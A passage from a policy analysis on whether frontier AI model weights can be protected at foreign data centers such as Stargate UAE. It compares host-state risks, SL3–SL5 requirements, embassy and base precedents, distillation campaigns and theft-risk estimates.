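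Controls that depend on people are harder to move abroad. Vetting is less effective where the host keeps the records, and staff sent from home need visas that the host can refuse. Training sites have research methods to protect as well as weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues say in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that protecting such methods against highly capable states could require limits on staff travel and communication. A company can impose such limits on a few dozen people on a compound, but their calls home still go over a phone network that the host runs.

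Someone also has to check that the controls work. The draft lets the company's own security chief approve a site, though Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives any assurance compared with government approval. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command carry out quarterly test attacks on strategically important AI systems, including physical break-ins. These tests would need only American permission in Virginia, but in Abu Dhabi a CIA officer attempting a break-in would risk arrest unless the host government had agreed to the test. A host that knows about the test can behave well until it is over.

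Tamper-resistant accelerators would help most abroad, because they should keep protecting the weights even after the host's officers have physical access to the hardware. Today's confidential computing doesn't reliably do this. If such accelerators become available and work, the developer will depend much less on the host for guards, visas and customs. Until then, neither a foreign site nor one in Texas can meet every requirement in the draft.

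### Who answers the alarm?

At an American site, a guard who can't stop an intruder calls the police, who are on the developer's side. The police at a foreign site are also on the developer's side if the intruder works for a third country. The Gulf monarchies have large, well-equipped security forces, and they may respond to an alarm faster than a county sheriff would.

A response force under the host country's control can't protect the site from that country, even if it is an ally. In Britain, for example, private guards can't carry guns, and an armed police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, protects nuclear power stations largely at the companies' expense. A British AI site that wanted armed protection would probably get something similar. Its officers would protect it well against Russia, but not against the British state, because they would answer to that state.

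Hiring foreign guards would not solve the problem either, because the host country licenses them and no private force could hold off an army. RAND (2024) lists both armed break-ins and military takeovers among the ways to reach weights. The United States has long stationed troops in the UAE, but using them against Emirati police to defend a company's building would be an attack on a partner.

Guards and strong doors can still delay intruders long enough for the keys to be erased and the accelerators' memory cleared. A five-minute delay should be enough if the machines can erase themselves without a command from abroad, but current accelerators lack the hardware to do this. Erasure also doesn't protect against anyone who gets in without triggering an alarm.

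### Serving customers doesn't fit the design

The draft describes a network for training, research and the developer's own use of its models. The network has no publicly accessible parts and no outside connections, so the design does not cover a data center that serves customers over the internet, in any country. At a 2025 conference, Thiergart listed whether inference could continue at SL5 as an open question.

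RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a more hopeful answer. It proposes SL5 facilities that only run finished models and says developers can build them now with proven technology. The design strictly separates the system's parts and connects them through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the design of each of the most critical components meets its specification.

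RAND's design gives up some of the model's usefulness by accepting limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so it contradicts Nevo's claim less than it seems to. The report recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also urges builders to start detailed design and prototyping, so "today" means that the components exist, not that anyone has a working center.

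Comer and Young (2026) describe similar trade-offs in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. In an exercise on protecting an AI data center against a state, they removed every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design had special-purpose machines, no networking, tight limits on what may enter the building and very few people on site. Users would have to accept delays and interruptions. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside", which is discouraging for efforts to secure a Gulf campus full of standard servers.

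Some commercial work could be done under those conditions. A site that produces a million tokens a second generates about 346 gigabytes of text a day, which fits on one drive. A courier could bring in a batch of documents and take the answers out the next morning. But six 346-gigabyte drives could also hold the whole two-terabyte model, so someone would have to check that the drives leaving the site contained only answers. The arrangement also wouldn't suit chatbots, because few people would wait that long for a reply.

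Under the draft, each company decides which models are dangerous or valuable enough to need SL5, and less risky ones can run outside the enclaves. A developer could therefore still serve customers from Abu Dhabi with its less sensitive models. But under this design it can't sell its most sensitive model over the internet from a foreign site and claim SL5 protection for it.

### What embassies and military bases have that a data center lacks

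The United States keeps some of its most sensitive secrets at embassies and bases abroad, but those sites have advantages that a company can't buy, so they don't show that model weights would be safe in a foreign data center.

An embassy's best-known advantage is legal immunity. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host's officials may not search an embassy's archives, arrest its diplomats or enter without the ambassador's consent. Marines guard more than 150 American embassies and consulates, and protecting classified material is one of their main jobs. Americans with security clearances do the most sensitive work. An ordinary commercial site has none of these protections, and the United States can't simply declare one to be part of an embassy, because the convention forbids using embassy premises in ways incompatible with diplomatic work.

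Even with these advantages, embassies have lost secrets to their hosts, who can still approach armed, cleared American guards and whose fire departments the embassies still need. In 1987 a court-martial convicted Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the US embassy in Moscow, of spying for the KGB, which had recruited him through a relationship with a Soviet woman who worked there. In 1991 American officials said that KGB officers had entered the same embassy among the firefighters during a fire that March and taken sensitive material.

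Immunity also lasts only as long as the host respects it. In November 1979, Iranian students stormed the American embassy in Tehran. Staff behind locked doors shredded documents for a few hours but didn't finish, and the Iranians later pieced many of the shredded pages back together and published them. Iran's leaders endorsed the seizure. The International Court of Justice ruled against Iran in 1980, and Iran ignored the ruling. A developer with encrypted weights should do better than the embassy staff did, since destroying a key is much faster than shredding paper files.

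Military bases are a closer match for a large data center. Al Dhafra, an Emirati air base near Abu Dhabi, has hosted about 3,500 American personnel and U-2 spy planes, so the United States has protected secret equipment in the country where Stargate UAE is being built. But a spy plane is much harder to copy than a file of model weights, and armed American troops controlled the equipment at Al Dhafra. The UAE had agreed to host those troops because it wanted their protection.

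The most useful case may be Incirlik, a Turkish air base where the United States kept about 50 nuclear bombs in 2016, according to outside estimates. The US government doesn't confirm where it stores them. After the failed coup that July, Turkey cut the base's outside power for almost a week and arrested its Turkish commander. The Americans used generators, and there is no sign that anyone touched the bombs. They were in vaults under American guard and had coded locks, so a thief would also have needed the codes to use them.

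That is the same idea as keeping the keys to encrypted weights at home, but the bombs stay locked in normal times, while a serving site has to keep its weights unlocked all day. The United States would also notice a missing bomb, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place.

The sites also differ in scale. The American embassy in Baghdad, the largest in the world, covers about 0.42 square kilometres, while the Abu Dhabi campus is planned to cover 26, about 62 times as much. The NSA's best-known secret data center, in Utah, uses up to 65 MW, about a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW. No government is publicly known to have guarded a gigawatt of secret computing anywhere, let alone abroad.

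In his plan for the United States, Nevo expects full-scale SL5 sites to cost tens of billions of dollars and wants the government to own them, with the Defense Department responsible for physical security and intelligence agencies for counterintelligence. Under a similar plan in the Gulf, the host would have to let another country's military and intelligence agencies do these jobs on a site that its own national champion is building.

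### SL3 and SL4 are more realistic, but mean less against the host

Lower security levels are easier to meet abroad. RAND researcher Jair Aguirre was due to present an SL3 standard at the July 2026 workshop, according to NIST. We found no published text of the standard, so RAND's 2024 benchmark is still the best guide.

A developer can meet most of the SL3 benchmark's requirements at a foreign site without a government's help, either on its own or through its contract with the operator. These include dedicated machines for weights, software that makes the weights hard to copy, frequent searches for intruders and hidden devices, paid break-in attempts and two independent layers of security. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the 2024 scale to research methods, says that the lower levels closely match practice that most frontier developers might already be following. IAPS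 suggests that a future standard for AI data centers should start with current best practice and become stricter in phases.

SL4 takes more work but still mostly depends on the developer. It requires isolated storage for the weights, a hardware limit on outgoing data, and specialized hardware wherever the system connects to the outside. The hardware has to pass a source code audit. The site also needs protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks that exploit radio emissions, a ban on personal devices near the machines, and thorough monitoring for unusual activity. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods that work in office networks may not cope with the amount of data in an AI system, but that is true in any country.

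RAND's benchmarks also cover models that customers use over the internet, and SL4's specialized connections leave room for such a service. SL4 is therefore probably the highest level that a site like Stargate UAE could reach while it serves customers normally. (This is inference from comparing RAND's benchmark with the SL5 draft.)

A data center in Abu Dhabi could be certified as meeting every requirement of the SL4 benchmark and still lose its weights to Emirati intelligence, because the Emirati government controls the guards' licenses and the technicians' visas. RAND's warning about intelligence services that use state power on their own soil applies here. Against China or Russia, the same site might be about as safe as a comparable one in Texas, provided the host's police and counterintelligence do their jobs.

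### An ally, a powerful partner or an American enclave

GCHQ's cable taps in Britain show that RAND's warning applies to allies too. Britain has one of the world's strongest signals intelligence agencies, so an allied service may be more capable than a Gulf one. Allies differ from Gulf states more in their motives and constraints than in their capability.

| | Close ally, such as Britain | Partner, such as the UAE | American-controlled enclave |
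|---|---|---|---|
| Host's skill | Very high | High, partly bought from abroad | Same as the surrounding country's |
| What restrains the host | Shared intelligence, courts, trade | Need for American chips and protection | A treaty, plus the same interests |
| Who guards the machines | Private guards and British police | Private guards and Emirati police | American guards, with the host's forces outside |
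| Who works there | Mostly residents with checkable records | Mostly foreign residents | Cleared Americans |
| What the host still controls | Police, power, law | Police, power, law, and G42 through its national security adviser | Power, water, roads and airspace |

(The comparison is a judgement from the cases in this section and earlier ones, not a published ranking.)

An ally is the better choice if the main worry is that the host government itself will steal the weights. Britain already hosts American secrets, including those at a large NSA station at Menwith Hill in Yorkshire, and it would lose access to intelligence it depends on if it were caught. But allies do spy on American companies. Pierre Marion, who ran France's foreign intelligence service in the early 1980s, later said he had set up a unit to collect business and technology secrets, including from American firms.

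The UAE has shown that a wealthy partner can buy the skills it lacks. Reuters reported in 2019 that former NSA employees had worked in Abu Dhabi on a hacking operation for the Emirati government. In 2021 three former members of the US intelligence community or military agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US charges over such work. Prosecutors said they had helped build tools that could break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything. The case is evidence that the UAE is able and willing to target systems abroad, but it doesn't involve model weights.

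An American-controlled enclave would be a fenced building inside the campus or on a military base, with legal immunity, American guards and cleared staff. It would remove several of the host's easiest routes to the weights, such as licensed guards and resident technicians. The host could still cut the power, as Turkey did, or try to recruit an insider. There is no known public plan for such an enclave in the Gulf, and creating one would require a treaty or a similar agreement.

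It might not need to be very big. At two kilowatts per accelerator, one megawatt runs 500 accelerators. If they are B300s, with eight to a copy, they can hold 62 copies of the two-terabyte model. At the 10,000 tokens a second per copy assumed earlier, that makes 620,000 tokens a second, slightly more than the average demand from ten million daily users in the earlier example. That is close to the whole population of the UAE. (The real speed could be several times higher or lower, and busy hours would need more machines.)

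Governments already guard buildings of that size abroad. Such a building could run the most sensitive model while the rest of the gigawatt ran models whose theft the developer could tolerate. As long as it served customers over the internet, it would remain an SL4 site rather than an SL5 one, even with unusually good guards. It would also be too small to train a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips or more, so this approach wouldn't help a developer that wants to train in the Gulf.

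## How much does a foreign site add to the risk of theft?

An American-guarded enclave in Abu Dhabi would do little good if a thief could steal the same model in San Francisco. A capable state can attack a developer's headquarters, networks and staff at home. It can also train its own model on the outputs of the developer's model, or take research ideas instead of weights. People who think the worry about location is overblown can cite evidence from 2026 for all of this.

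### Attacks on developers at home

Spies and criminals steal large amounts of data without going near the victim's building. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group, which the company links to the Russian state, that stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. The group also compromised at least three companies that run hotel wifi to reach guests such as Ukrainian officials. In a separate case, criminals took more than a terabyte of data, over half the size of the two-terabyte model, from a technology provider.

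Anthropic doesn't say that any of these victims was a frontier AI developer, and a developer ought to watch its outgoing traffic more closely. But developers have had break-ins too. IAPS notes that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the hacker had read employees' discussions of the company's technology on an internal forum but hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

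### Training on a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can distill a developer's model too, by opening accounts under false names and asking it millions of questions.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

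The US government backs the general accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. It calls distillation the core of their strategy and says the Chinese government probably knows about it. The advisory gets at least one detail wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse the American companies of training on other people's data without permission.

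Nobody has published a good measure of how much the distillers gained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't give a precise figure.

Distillation can be done from anywhere, and it reduces the incentive to steal a model that customers can already use. But it produces only an imitation, requires chips for training, and is hard to do without query access to the original model. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. A state that wants an unreleased model still has to steal the weights. The distillation campaigns also suggest that Chinese companies badly want American capabilities, which would also be a motive for theft.

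### Taking the ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a country two years behind on methods needs eight times as much computing for the same result, and could close the gap by stealing the methods it lacks.

Ideas are harder to guard than weights because a person can carry them out in his head. The experts in RAND's study rated human intelligence as the most serious threat, including employees who say too much at a conference or a party. They also judged several of the report's 44 attack vectors, such as exposed passwords and approaches to former employees, to be feasible even for amateurs. (These are the opinions of 20 experts, not counts of actual thefts.)

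A stolen method can improve several generations of models, and stolen weights also reveal some of the methods behind a model. Most people who know these methods work at the developer's home offices, so a foreign site adds little to the risk that methods are stolen unless it trains models.

### Why another site still matters

As the objection shows, a developer can lose a great deal without ever building abroad. But building abroad can still add to the risk, because it creates a new route for theft while the routes at home remain. When RAND turned from the theft of weights to the theft of ideas, it kept "additional (less secure) copies" on its list of attack vectors.

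A new site can also expose the weights to new thieves. China's intelligence services may be able to break into a San Francisco office. The Emirati service might find that hard, but it has a much better chance in a building that its own government controls.

The effect on the total depends on how well the developer protects everything else. Suppose a foreign site has a 5% chance each year of losing the weights, and that thefts at home and abroad are independent, so that one makes the other neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then

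1 − (1 − risk at home) × (1 − risk at the site).

If a developer faces a 2% risk of theft at home and a foreign site adds an independent 5% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%. These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

| | Well-defended developer | Poorly defended developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk at home | 2% | 30% |
| Yearly risk with the foreign site | 6.9% | 33.5% |
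| Five-year risk at home | 9.6% | 83.2% |
| Five-year risk with the foreign site | 30.1% | 87.0% |

The same site more than triples the well-defended developer's yearly risk and raises the poorly defended developer's by about an eighth. The poorly defended developer should fix its home security first. Halving its home risk to 15% would bring its total risk with the foreign site to about 19%, well below the 30% it faces now without one. The well-defended developer has little left to gain at home, and most of its remaining risk is in Abu Dhabi.

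The objection is therefore strongest now, if developers are as far from SL5 as the experts think. It will weaken as their security improves, because a thief who finds headquarters well protected will look for a copy that is easier to steal.

Some of the increase would come with any new site, even a domestic one. A developer that needs more capacity would otherwise build another site in the United States, and the weights could be stolen from there too. If that site's yearly risk were 1%, the well-defended developer's total would be 3.0%. The foreign location would then account for 3.9 of the 4.9 percentage points that the foreign site adds. Spreading the capacity across three foreign sites, each with a 5% risk, would raise the total to 16%.

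The calculation also covers only the chance of at least one theft. If China has already copied a model from San Francisco, a second theft by another government still gives that government the model.

### When the risks aren't independent

The same group might attack both sites, or the same software flaw might let attackers into both. In the extreme case, any attack that succeeded at the lower-risk site would also succeed at the other.

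| | Home alone | With the site, full overlap | With the site, independent | With the site, never in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defended developer | 2% | 5% | 6.9% | 7% |
| Poorly defended developer | 30% | 30% | 33.5% | 35% |

With full overlap, the site adds no risk for the poorly defended developer, because anyone who could steal the weights there would have stolen them from headquarters anyway. It still adds three points for the well-defended developer. Overlap is less likely when the thief is the host government, because its advantages apply only within its own borders.

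A foreign site can also change the risk at home. A stolen administrator's login in Abu Dhabi might work in California, and a security team that has to cover two countries may protect both sites less well. If this doubled the home risk to 4%, the well-defended developer's total risk would be 8.8%. The home risk could also fall, because an attacker with only one good team might move it from California to Abu Dhabi. If that cut the home risk to 1%, the total would be about 6%. The figure that assumes the two risks are independent is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for this developer, but it leaves out most of what a careful attacker would do with access to one site.

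### Who sees grave risk

IAPS warns about sites outside the West, but it also says AI data centers in general "are not on track to be secure" against advanced states. It expects private companies to spend too little on security because some of the harm from a breach would fall on others. It recommends a security standard, research funding, incident reporting and fewer Chinese components, but it doesn't recommend keeping data centers at home.

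Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that putting the largest clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships would create an irreversible security risk. He warned that the weights could end up in China, or that the host country could seize the data centers when the AI race became intense. He thought the United States had enough natural gas to power these clusters at home.

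Two researchers took a similar view in Transformer in late 2024, though neither put a figure on the added risk. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND expected it to be "significantly harder to adequately secure model weights" abroad. Konstantin Pilz of the Special Competitive Studies Project said China would find it a lot easier to steal models trained there, partly because the United States would be less able to investigate and prevent theft.

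The position of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is less clear. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for rules requiring developers to protect their weights with strong security standards, test their defenses regularly and work with the government against major attackers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an earlier essay in which he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and singled out China. In that essay, he treats other undemocratic countries with large data centers as a lesser danger, but warns that their governments could seize the buildings and use the AI inside.

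### Who sees manageable risk and strategic gain

American officials defended the Gulf deals mainly as a way to spread American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the Emirati agreement a major step towards "U.S. AI dominance", according to The Cipher Brief. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said security agreements and a "trust-but-verify" approach could easily deal with diversion. A group of Democratic senators called the deals a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls, and the Republican chair of the House committee on China asked for "verifiable guardrails". Both sides were arguing mostly about chips, and checks that would reveal a missing rack would not necessarily protect the weights.

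The companies make a similar case. Brad Smith of Microsoft told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the race with China would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopts. OpenAI says its foreign projects are a way to spread AI that reflects democratic values. Core42 calls its controls the gold standard. All three companies have money at stake in the sites, and none has published an estimate of the risk that weights will be stolen.

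Some outside experts take a middle position. Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, visited an Emirati data center and told The Cipher Brief that its controls were robust "in many ways". She also said American cloud companies would operate about 80% of the computing power going to the UAE. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, thought sufficient safeguards would be "very difficult but not impossible", and wanted the world's largest data centers to stay in the United States.

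Brookings asks which workloads may go where and under what conditions, which seems more useful than asking for a general yes or no. It plans to assess the likelihood and severity of the threats in later papers. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds the project, and Google needs no license to equip its Emirati sites.

### What they disagree about

Much of the dispute is about the host's loyalty. Someone who trusts the Emirati government might put the site's yearly risk at 1%, which gives the well-defended developer a total of 3%, while someone who expects it to steal might say 20%, which gives nearly 22%. Egan points out that China is the largest trading partner of both the UAE and Saudi Arabia. She would judge hosts by how well their interests align with America's and wouldn't require them to be democracies. But interests can change during the life of a data center, and Adamson warns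 that current allies may become competitors.

They also disagree about what would happen if the United States blocked chip exports. Transformer reports the worry that this would push Gulf states closer to China and slow American AI. But China might struggle to replace American suppliers. According to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in 2025 and China had 14%.

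Data centers kept out of the Gulf wouldn't all have to be built in America. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and proposes that democracies pool their sites, power and capital. It also finds that differences in land and labor costs matter little, because computing equipment is most of the expense and costs about the same everywhere.

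The strategic case for the Gulf also holds if developers send only older models there, because Washington can still sell the chips. Withholding the newest models would weaken the commercial offer to the host, but Washington would keep most of the influence that officials say they want.

Finally, they disagree about how long a stolen model stays valuable. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security, so China would gain about seven months by stealing a model on its release day but only about two by stealing it five months later. If the model mainly answers customers' questions, the loss is costly but temporary. If it can do much of the work of AI research, the thief can use those months to build a better model and may keep the advantage indefinitely.

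In June 2026, Amodei thought that one or two more years of steady progress would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If he is right, the most worrying thefts would be those between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach its full gigawatt within that period, in early 2028.
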